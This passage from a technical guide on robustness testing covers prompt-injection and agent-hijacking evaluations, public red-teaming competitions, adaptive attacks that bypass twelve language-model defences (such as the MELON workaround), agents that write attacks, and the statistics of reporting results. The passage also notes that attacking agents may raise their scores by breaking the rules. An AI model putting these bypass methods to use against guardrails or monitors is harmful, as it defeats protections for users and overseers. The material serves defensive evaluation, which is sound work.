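CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the Workspace user tasks. They measured success on Workspace tasks they had set aside, to avoid rewarding attacks that worked only on the tasks used to write them. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the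 other three environments, although the testers had developed them only on Workspace tasks.

The model was the same in both tests, so the 70-point difference came from the attacks. This is good evidence for the distinction Rando and colleagues draw between typical attacks and the worst case. The new Sonnet was much more robust than its predecessor against known attacks, but a few skilled people could still hijack it most of the time.

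CAISI also measured the effect of repeated attempts. A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so an attack that fails once may work the next time. CAISI used five injection tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25, so the agent must have resisted some attacks quite reliably.

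Some testers remove this randomness. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo on 13 models at temperature zero, where a model picks its most likely next token. This makes runs easier to repeat, but it doesn't measure what an attacker would gain from repeated attempts at the normal setting. Testers should base the number of attempts on the threat model. An attacker can email the authority's agent every day for a month, but one who plants text in a document that the agent reads once gets only one attempt.

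The attack success rate also varied widely among the five tasks, which the average does not show. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could give the attacker control of the user's computer. The file theft succeeded much less often, but one success would be very harmful. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the rate for each injection task as well as the average.

CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and published the improved version. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* packages the benchmark for Inspect, a British government testing framework, so testers can install and run it with a few commands.

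### Public competitions

A public competition can produce more attacks than a small team could invent. The security company Gray Swan ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, in which participants attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. They could not see the models' names. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts for a share of $171,800 in prizes. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants found successful attacks on every model.

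These successes include more than prompt injection as defined here. Some participants hid instructions in data that the agent read, but others argued with the agent directly in the chat, and some attacks sought forbidden information. The hidden, or indirect, attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones.

An automated judge ruled on each entry first, and participants could appeal to human experts. They had little reason to appeal when the judge wrongly accepted an attack, so the 62,000 successes probably include some false ones. The organisers later used a stricter judge to select 4,700 attacks for a benchmark, which they ran on 19 models. With one attack attempt per scenario, agents broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models.

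The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed came later and covered only indirect prompt injection. There were 464 participants and 13 models, and the agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Its figures show how much a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt:

| Stage | Number | Successes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tried on an agent | 271,588 | 3.2% |
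| Attacks submitted for judging | 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Attacks judged successful | 8,648 | |

Participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack, so they submitted their better ones. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate over all attempts, including those not submitted. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model, with 0.5% of attacks succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust, with 8.5%.

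Requiring attacks to stay hidden lowers these rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action about 16% of the time, but only about half of those attacks also passed the judge. The 16% figure is more relevant to a company that worries about the action itself, whether or not the user notices.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability in a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, as few real attackers would. But the rates also count every failed attempt, including those by beginners, whereas a real attacker who finds an attack that works will use it again. Successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked at least half the time when the researchers reran them on the same model. An attacker who already has a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has a chance of success much closer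 to 50% than to 0.5%. Participants found at least one such attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

Competitions are also limited as a measurement because participants choose their own targets, so the models don't get equal attention, and nobody can repeat the event exactly. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says competitions are useful mainly because people keep looking for new attacks, while models become robust to the ones in fixed benchmarks. To get a repeatable test, Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them on every model. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while those that had beaten the least robust models rarely worked on the most robust. It therefore makes sense to build a test from attacks that beat robust models, even if there are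 fewer such attacks.

Gray Swan relaunched its platform in October 2026 with a $300,000 competition in indirect prompt injection. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that fewer people now have the skills to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical knowledge than fooling a chatbot. A fall in successful attacks over time could therefore mean better models or fewer capable attackers. Developers also use the contests as evidence about their own products. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes the October competition among the outside evaluations of its new model.

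### Results for leading models in 2026

Some developers now publish how often attacks succeed after different numbers of attempts. The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's coverage of its February 2026 system card, the report on a model's testing that its developer publishes at release. The figures for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

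| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Writing code, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| | Operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

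In the table, the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts ranges from zero to 78.6%, depending on what the agent is doing. A buyer who wants an agent to fill in web forms therefore can't rely on the coding result. The added safeguards helped, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. Opus 4.6 had a higher single-attempt rate than Opus 4.5, but the tests were different, so this doesn't mean that it is less robust. On the Gray Swan benchmark, rival models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates of up to 92%.

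Newer models have done better on at least some tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark. But the improvement was not general, since Mythos 5 fell between two earlier Anthropic models on the company's own tests of coding and computer use. Anthropic has since replaced it, most recently with the models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

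Published success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 differ widely. The rate was 0.5% over all attempts in the competition, 2.5% for the 2,679 attacks collected there, 4.7% for a single very strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. All of these rates may be accurate, but only the last two describe a skilled attacker who can keep trying.

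## Checking that the attacks were strong enough

CAISI's testers raised the success rate against one agent from 11% to 81% by changing only the attacks. A tester who had stopped at 11% would have reported that the agent was fairly robust, and nothing in the data would have looked wrong. In any robustness test, an attack may fail because the model is robust or because the tester chose, tuned or programmed the attack badly.

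A bug in an attack usually makes the model seem more robust, so the developer of a defence has little reason to look for one. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise developers to try as hard as they can to break a defence once they have finished it.

### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks on classifiers follow the gradient. A defence can make these attacks fail by making the gradient useless, even though altered images that the classifier gets wrong still exist. This is called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the classifier. Raising a value from 0.66 to 0.67 has no effect, because both round to 0.7, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a value from 0.64 to 0.66 changes the rounded value from 0.6 to 0.7, and an attacker who finds enough changes like this can still make the classifier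 get the image wrong.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The nine came with claims of white-box robustness but no proofs. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly, while staying within the threat model that each defence's own developers had stated. They found three causes of masking and a way around each:

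- Shattered gradients come from operations such as rounding, which make the gradient zero, missing or wrong. The attacker runs the defence as usual to get the model's answer, but computes the gradient as if a smoother operation had taken its place. JPEG compression changes a picture only slightly, so the attacker can simply compute the gradient as if there were no compression.
- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly change the picture or the network, so that a gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next. The attacker averages the gradient over several random draws. Ten draws per step were enough to reduce one defence's accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.031, about 8/255.
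- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a program that cleans up the picture again and again. The attacker can rewrite the search in terms of other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

The attack that cost MeanSparse its first place on RobustBench used the first of these methods.

One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, whereas a model with adversarial training alone kept 47%. In the developers' own tests, pictures prepared on a different model had lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access to the model should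 do at least as much damage as one without it, so this result suggested that the white-box attack was too weak.

Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers had said that a stronger attack, which took many of these random choices into account, was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging over those choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. The two defences that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and their developers' claims held up.

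### Warning signs

Carlini and colleagues turned this kind of experience into a checklist in 2019. A tester can run the main checks on about a hundred pictures before starting the full experiment:

1. Attack the model with the defence switched off. The attack should nearly always succeed. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, or some part of the model that nobody meant as a defence is interfering with it.
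2. Compare one step with many. PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM. If it does less, it is probably getting stuck. The loss on a single picture should mostly rise from step to step, and if it jumps up and down, shorter steps may help.
3. Double the number of steps. Robust accuracy should stay the same, and if it falls, the first run stopped too early. At 8/255, white-box attacks usually level off within 100 or 1,000 steps, but one defence took a million. Query attacks can take more than 100,000 queries.
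4. Raise the budget. Accuracy should keep falling, and it should reach zero when there is no limit. At an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey, no classifier can do better than guessing. If accuracy stays well above that level, the attack isn't working.
5. Compare the white-box attack with a query attack and a transfer attack at the same budget. The white-box attack should do more damage. If it does less, the model is probably masking its gradients.
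6. Try at least 10,000 random changes to each picture. If they fool the model on pictures that the gradient attack couldn't spoil, the gradient attack needs improving.

If the defence makes a random choice, the tester should also fix that choice and confirm that the attack then succeeds. Habibi and colleagues' randomised model fails the fifth check because a transfer attack did the most damage to it.

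Averages can hide a failure of the fifth check. Suppose a white-box attack fools the model on 60 of 100 pictures and a query attack fools it on 50, including 20 on which the white-box attack failed. The white-box attack does better on average, as it should, but a white-box attacker could have fooled the model on at least 80 pictures. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each picture by the most damaging attack on it, which lowers robust accuracy here from 40% to 20%.

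They also warn that their list is "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every check, because the checks find faults in known attacks and can't produce new ones. The tester therefore also needs an adaptive attack.

For example, suppose a detector $d$ gives each picture a suspicion score and rejects pictures with high scores. An ordinary attack may fool the classifier $f$ but set off the detector. An adaptive attacker searches for a picture that gets past both:

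$$\max_{x'}\; L\big(f(x'),y\big) - \lambda\, d(x')$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to evading the detector. The attacker raises $\lambda$ if the detector rejects most of the altered pictures and lowers it if the classifier labels them correctly. A new attack can easily fail on every model, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying it first on a model known to be weak.

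### A tutorial with 12 aerial images

HEART's *How to Create Defenses* is a tutorial for beginners, and its results show several of the warning signs. Its classifier has six classes, including "Building" and "Construction Site", so the task is similar to the planning authority's. The test set has only 12 images, so each image accounts for 8.3 percentage points and small differences mean little.

| Model | Images | Correct out of 12 |
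|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Unaltered | 9 (75%) |
| Undefended | PGD | 4 (33%) |
| After adversarial training | PGD, made for the old model | 7 (58%) |
| After adversarial training | PGD, remade for the new model | 4 (33%) |
| With JPEG compression | Unaltered | 7 (58%) |
| With JPEG compression | PGD, made for the undefended model | 7 (58%) |
| With variance minimisation | PGD, made for the undefended model | 8 (67%) |
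| With variance minimisation | HopSkipJump, made for the undefended model | 6 (50%) |

The first defence is adversarial training. When the code remakes the attack for the newly trained model, accuracy is 33%, the same as before the defence, so the new model is no more robust than the old one. Accuracy on the old attacked images rises to 58%, but only because those images were made for the old model. A tester who used only the old images would wrongly conclude that the defence had recovered 25 percentage points of accuracy.

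The training may hardly have changed the model. An optimiser updates a model's parameters during training. The code creates one for the original model, then copies the model and uses the same optimiser to train the copy, so the updates probably never reached the copy's parameters. This kind of network also keeps running averages of its internal values. Those could still change, which may have been enough to spoil the old attack. Clean accuracy also stayed at exactly 75% after 20 rounds of training on altered versions of the same 12 images, which would be odd if the model had been learning.

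In the test of JPEG compression, accuracy was 58% both with and without the attack. However, the code made the attacked images for the undefended model, so the attack did not account for the compression. The code was also meant to start from a fresh classifier, but it copies the one left over from adversarial training. That classifier had already scored 58% on attacked images of this kind without compression, so the test gives no evidence that compression helped. With compression, the classifier also seems to have got two fewer unaltered images right.

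The next defence, variance minimisation, discards some of the pixels and fills the gaps in smoothly. The tutorial prints a clean accuracy of 58% and a robust accuracy of 67% for it. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy in a sound test, because an attacker can always leave an image unaltered. The likely cause is that the tutorial reuses the metric it created for JPEG compression. The metric's source code (HEART, 2024) shows that it stores the model's predictions on the unaltered images when it is created, and calculates clean accuracy from those predictions from then on. The 58% therefore comes from JPEG compression, and the code never measures the clean accuracy of variance minimisation, only its robust accuracy of 67%. Creating a new metric for each defence would fix this.

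HopSkipJump, a black-box attack, does more damage to this defence than PGD (50% against 67%). This is not clearly a failure of the fifth check, because PGD was a white-box attack only on the undefended model, and neither attack took account of the defence. When Athalye and colleagues did take account of such defences, they got past both JPEG compression and variance minimisation, and reduced the strongest defence in that group to 0% accuracy on ImageNet.

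HopSkipJump also fails the fourth check. It has no perturbation budget, so it should fool the undefended model on every image. But in a later tutorial result, mislabelled "defended", the undefended model still classifies 6 of the 12 images correctly. HopSkipJump has to start from an image that the model classifies differently from the original. The tutorial's settings probably allow only one random try at finding such an image, and the attack can't begin if that try fails.

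The same fault may affect the tutorial's lesson on detection. A small network learns to tell attacked images from unaltered ones, and then flags all 12 of the PGD images, none of the unaltered ones and 3 of the 12 from HopSkipJump. The detector had trained on those PGD images, so its 100% detection rate on them is not impressive. HopSkipJump apparently fooled the classifier on only three of the nine images it had classified correctly. If the attack returned the others unaltered, the detector was correct not to flag them, and its 25% rate would not be evidence that a detector trained on one kind of attack misses another, although that is a common problem. A tester could settle this by saving the images and measuring how far each differs from its original.

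### The same attack in different libraries

A tester can choose the right attack but use a poor implementation of it. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks under the same query limit and found five programming errors. Many implementations also return the last picture they tried, even if an earlier one was better.

To compare implementations, they plot robust accuracy against the perturbation budget for each one. They also draw the curve for an ideal attacker who uses whichever attack works best on each picture. The score, called optimality, is

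$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{c\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

where $c$ is the clean accuracy, $\varepsilon_0$ is the budget at which the ideal attacker brings accuracy to zero, and $A$ and $A^{*}$ are the areas under the two curves up to that budget. If clean accuracy is 0.9 and the ideal attacker needs 10 steps, $c\,\varepsilon_0$ is 9. With an area of 3 for the ideal attacker and 6 for the implementation, optimality is 3/6, or 50%. An attack that never succeeds within that range scores zero.

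Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that APGD, the attack behind half of AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. They attribute such gaps to implementation details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. This matters to HEART users because HEART takes its attacks from ART, although later versions may behave differently. The 26% is not a success rate and doesn't show by how many percentage points ART overstates robustness.

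Testers can check their attack code by first running it on a public model with a known result. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the accuracy of the undefended CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench should fall to 0%, and that of the best defended model to about 74%. If the defended model stays at 85%, the code needs repair before it is used on other models.

Language-model tools have similar faults. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) found bugs in how existing tools filter tokens, format the conversation and generate several answers at once. Fixing them raised attack success rates by up to 28%, with no change to the attacks' design. A wrongly formatted conversation, for instance, gives the model input it would never receive in normal use, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the real system would resist it.

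### Twelve language-model defences

Developers of defences for language models have often tested them on fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 such defences with methods adjusted to each one. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adjusted attacks got past all 12 and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

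Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks all repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes texts, scores the system's responses, selects the best texts and uses them to produce the next round. In one version, a language model rewrites the most successful texts so far. In another, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. A third uses gradients, which the researchers found unreliable for text. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

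| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Above 90% |
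| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A low attack success rate on a public benchmark was therefore almost no evidence that a defense would withstand an attacker who could adapt.

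MELON is an example of a defence that is easier to beat when the attacker knows how it works. It first runs the agent normally and records its tool calls. It then runs the agent again on the same material, but replaces the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from instructions planted in the material, so MELON raises an alarm. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any information about this method. When the search had full details of MELON, it found a simple way around it, adding a note that told the agent to ignore the planted instructions if its task was to summarise. The agent then followed the planted instructions only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

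These figures show that determined attackers can beat the defences, but they don't measure how much effort that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power. For attacks on filters, they also gave it the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker may not see. The rates aren't comparable between defences, because they tested each defence in its original set-up. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unskilled attackers.

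On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. This comparison favours the humans, since a case counted as a success for them if any one of several hundred people succeeded. Even so, a tester who relied on the search alone would have called almost a third of those cases secure when they weren't.

### AI agents as attackers

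Few organisations can find 500 volunteers, and specialists who can write adaptive attacks are scarce. AI agents may be able to do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. The agent receives the paper and code for a defence and has to produce altered images that defeat it. Twenty-four of the implementations come from a course on attacking defences and have clean, simple code. The other 51 are researchers' original code, which is often messy and poorly documented.

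The updated results that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published that July show how much this difference matters:

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Real research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models perform about equally well on the exercises, but the newer one breaks more than twice as many of the real defences. Some of these defences already had published attacks, which the models might have seen in training. Having seen them probably made little difference, because the early agents did no better when given the attack paper. All of these models are now old, and current agents would probably break more defences.

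By 2026, researchers were using agents to write attack algorithms that work on many models. The agent in *Claudini* (2026) develops white-box algorithms that search for a short string of tokens that makes a language model produce a chosen output. It receives more than 30 existing algorithms and their results, then writes a new one, tests it on a computing cluster and studies the result, repeating this about a hundred times. Testing on a separate set of targets, which the agent never sees, guards against algorithms that work only on the examples used to develop them.

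The agent developed its best algorithm by attacking three small models to make them output random tokens. The researchers then used this algorithm for prompt injection on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's SecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks. It succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing algorithm succeeded on 82%, even with its settings tuned automatically. Against an OpenAI model that screens requests for dangerous content, agents in two separate runs reached success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 48% for the best existing algorithm.

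Most of the improvement came from combining and tuning existing ideas, and truly new ones were rare. The agents also depended heavily on the library of existing algorithms. A lower loss is better for the attacker, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the full library, compared with 2.12 when it started with only one old algorithm.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that write code. Its researcher agent looks for general weaknesses, such as a type of message that the target accepts too readily, and turns them into attacks on new cases. With one attack per case, the attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the strongest automated search. The researcher agent and the searches ran on different language models in that comparison, which may account for part of the gap.

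*Claudini* argues that an attack by such an agent should be the minimum for testing any defence. This seems reasonable for white-box tests, because it removes the main excuse for leaving out adaptive attacks. The planning authority no longer has to wait for a specialist to add the adaptive attacks missing from its list of 252 runs. It could give an agent each defence's code, an attack library and some practice images, then measure the result on images the agent hasn't seen. Somebody would still have to check that the altered images respect the threat model, since an agent may raise its score by breaking the rules. If the agent fails, the failure has the same two possible explanations as any other failed attack.

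### What NIST's proof says about lasting security

On 9 June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof as support for a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their AI systems. The proof is by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden prompts. It adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. The argument runs as follows:

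1. Take a large number $n$ and the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$ bits".
2. There are only finitely many programs of $n$ bits or fewer, but infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true of some of them.
3. Suppose a checker, meaning any program that verifies proofs, could confirm the statement for one such prompt. Someone could then write a search program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
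4. The search program consists of some fixed code and the number $n$, which takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down, or 20 bits if $n$ is a million. For large $n$, the program is therefore shorter than $n$ bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program so short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't confirm the statement for any prompt.

A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

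The proof shows that every checker fails to confirm some truths about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy, but this doesn't follow from the proof alone. The statement the checker can't confirm is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful or whether a filter would block it. For example, the theorem also applies to the checker for a filter that blocks every prompt, yet no harmful prompt gets past that filter.

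The practical advice is still sound. Vassilev points out that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and that defenders can make attacks harder by searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules to cover them. Researchers have repeatedly defeated published defences, from the seven in 2018 to the 12 in 2025, which is more direct evidence that a guardrail needs regular retesting. After each update, the tester should remake the attacks as well as rerun the old ones, as HEART's adversarial training example shows.

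The theorem also doesn't specify how often attacks succeed, what they cost or how long they take. It applies equally to a guardrail that fails once an hour and one that fails once in ten years, so a developer can't use it to excuse a poor test result. It doesn't rule out narrower guarantees either. Randomised smoothing can still certify that a classifier's answer for one picture won't change within a small radius of that picture, and an agent with no tool for sending email can't send one, whatever prompt it receives.

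## Sampling error, fair comparison and reporting

A tester who repeats an attack test after every update will usually get slightly different figures. Before acting on a difference, the tester needs to know whether chance alone could have produced it and whether the two figures measure the same thing.

### An interval for one result

In HEART's tutorial, the undefended classifier got 4 of 12 attacked images right, or 33%. With another twelve images it could easily have got two or six right. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. If testers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent inputs, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples:

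$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.96, and the interval for 4 of 12 runs from about 14% to 61%. With one of the tutorial's defences, the classifier got 7 of 12 right, or 58%. That is inside the interval, so the rise is no evidence that the defence helped. If the classifier had got the same share of 1,000 images right without the defence, the interval would run from about 30% to 36%, and a rise to 58% would be clear.

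A simpler formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives similar results in large samples but is unreliable when successes are very rare. If an attack fails in all 100 trials, the simpler formula gives a range from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

The planning authority claimed a robust accuracy of at least 80% on 400 pictures of building sites. If the classifier gets 328 of them right (82%), the claim holds for those 400 pictures under the attacks tried. But the confidence interval runs from 78% to 85%, so accuracy on building sites in general might be below 80%. The classifier would have to get 336 right for the lower end of the interval to reach 80%.

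NIST's *New Report*, the February 2026 announcement of its guidance on evaluation statistics (AI 800-3), makes the same distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a tester has to choose one and compute the interval for it. NIST also demonstrates a regression method that estimates each question's difficulty. This method often gives narrower intervals but needs more assumptions about the data.

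The Wilson formula assumes that inputs are independent, but in many test sets they aren't. AgentDojo's original 629 pairs, for example, combine only 97 user tasks with 27 injection tasks, so an interval computed for 629 independent cases would be too narrow. The interval also accounts only for random variation in which inputs the tester drew, not for the risk that the attack was too weak.

### Two models on the same inputs

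Suppose classifiers A and B face the same attack on the same 1,000 pictures. A gets 600 right, with a confidence interval from 57% to 63%, and B gets 630 right, with an interval from 60% to 66%. The overlap between these intervals doesn't settle whether B is better. The comparison depends on the pictures that only one classifier gets right, because pictures that are easy for both or hard for both don't help to show which is better.

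| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 580 | 380 |
| Only A right | 20 | 220 |
| Only B right | 50 | 250 |
| Both wrong | 350 | 150 |
| 95% interval for B's lead | 1.4 to 4.6 points | −1.2 to 7.2 points |

B leads by three points in both columns, but only the first is good evidence that B is better. If $a$ is the number of pictures that only A gets right and $b$ the number that only B gets right, the approximate interval for B's lead is

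$$\frac{b-a}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{a+b-\frac{(b-a)^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the classifiers were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 20 would occur less than once in a thousand tests, and one at least as uneven as 250 to 220 about once in six. In HEART's tutorial, even if all three extra images had changed from wrong to right and none the other way, equally good classifiers would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time.

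The attack usually alters each picture differently for each classifier, so the tester pairs the results by original picture. This requires a saved result for every picture, so two accuracy figures in a published table aren't enough.

For measures without a simple formula, such as average precision, the tester can use the bootstrap. A script draws 1,000 pictures at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, and recomputes the difference between the models. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends resampling whatever unit the test design calls for. When two models are tested on the same inputs, the unit is the pair of results for each input. If the aerial photographs came from 20 flights, drawing whole flights would be sensible.

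Testers need to be more cautious when they make many comparisons. If a tester compares each of 20 useless defences with no defence, at the 95% level and on separate pictures, the chance that at least one appears to make a difference is 64%. The simplest remedy is to test the apparent winner again on new pictures.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

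$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A 5% chance per attempt becomes 92% over 50 attempts. The formula is correct for one input with a fixed chance of success, but testers often apply it to an average over many inputs, where it can be badly wrong. The Decoder's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 show the gap:

| Attempts | Predicted from the rate for one attempt | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 4.7% |
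| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The likely reason is that some inputs are much harder to attack than others. An average success rate of 5% could mean that each attempt has a 5% chance of working on any input, in which case 50 attempts per input break 92% of them. It could also mean that the attack always works on one input in twenty and never on the rest, in which case 50 attempts break the same 5% as one attempt. The two systems need different repairs. In the second, an attacker who wants the outcome from one of the vulnerable inputs is certain to get it, which the average doesn't show. A report should therefore include the number of successes for each input.

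Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these differences directly. They assume that the chances of success vary between harmful requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If $S_n$ is the share of requests broken within $n$ attempts, the share after a larger number $N$ is roughly

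$$S_N \approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

A small $\alpha$ means many requests are very hard to break, so the success rate rises slowly. For Opus 4.5, the share of unbroken cases fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.25. If the trend continued, 1,000 attempts would break about 79% of cases. This is a rough guess from two points, but it is more believable than the 99% that the simple formula gives for only 100 attempts.

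Differences between inputs can also change which attack looks best. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack that randomly changes the prompt did worse than ADV-LLM, a more sophisticated attack, on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A tester who ran each attack once would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the better choice for an attacker who keeps trying.

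Attempts on the same input may not be independent. An attacker who reads the replies can improve the next attempt, and an operator may block an account after the third suspicious message. Measuring success at the number of attempts in the threat model is therefore better than calculating it from the success rate for a single attempt.

### Correcting a judge's errors

Success rates for language models often depend on an automated judge, and its mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $q$ the share of real successes that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags as successes. The judge will report a rate of

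$$r=\theta q+(1-\theta)f$$

If 2% of attacks truly succeed, and a judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured success rate would be 6.7% (1.8% from real successes plus 4.9% from false alarms). That is more than three times the true rate, and almost three-quarters of the measured successes are false alarms.

If people label a sample of the outputs, the tester can estimate $q$ and $f$ and solve for the true rate:

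$$\theta=\frac{r-f}{q-f}$$

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and add an interval that covers both the test and the labelled sample. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{q-f}\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q(1-q)}{m_1}}$$

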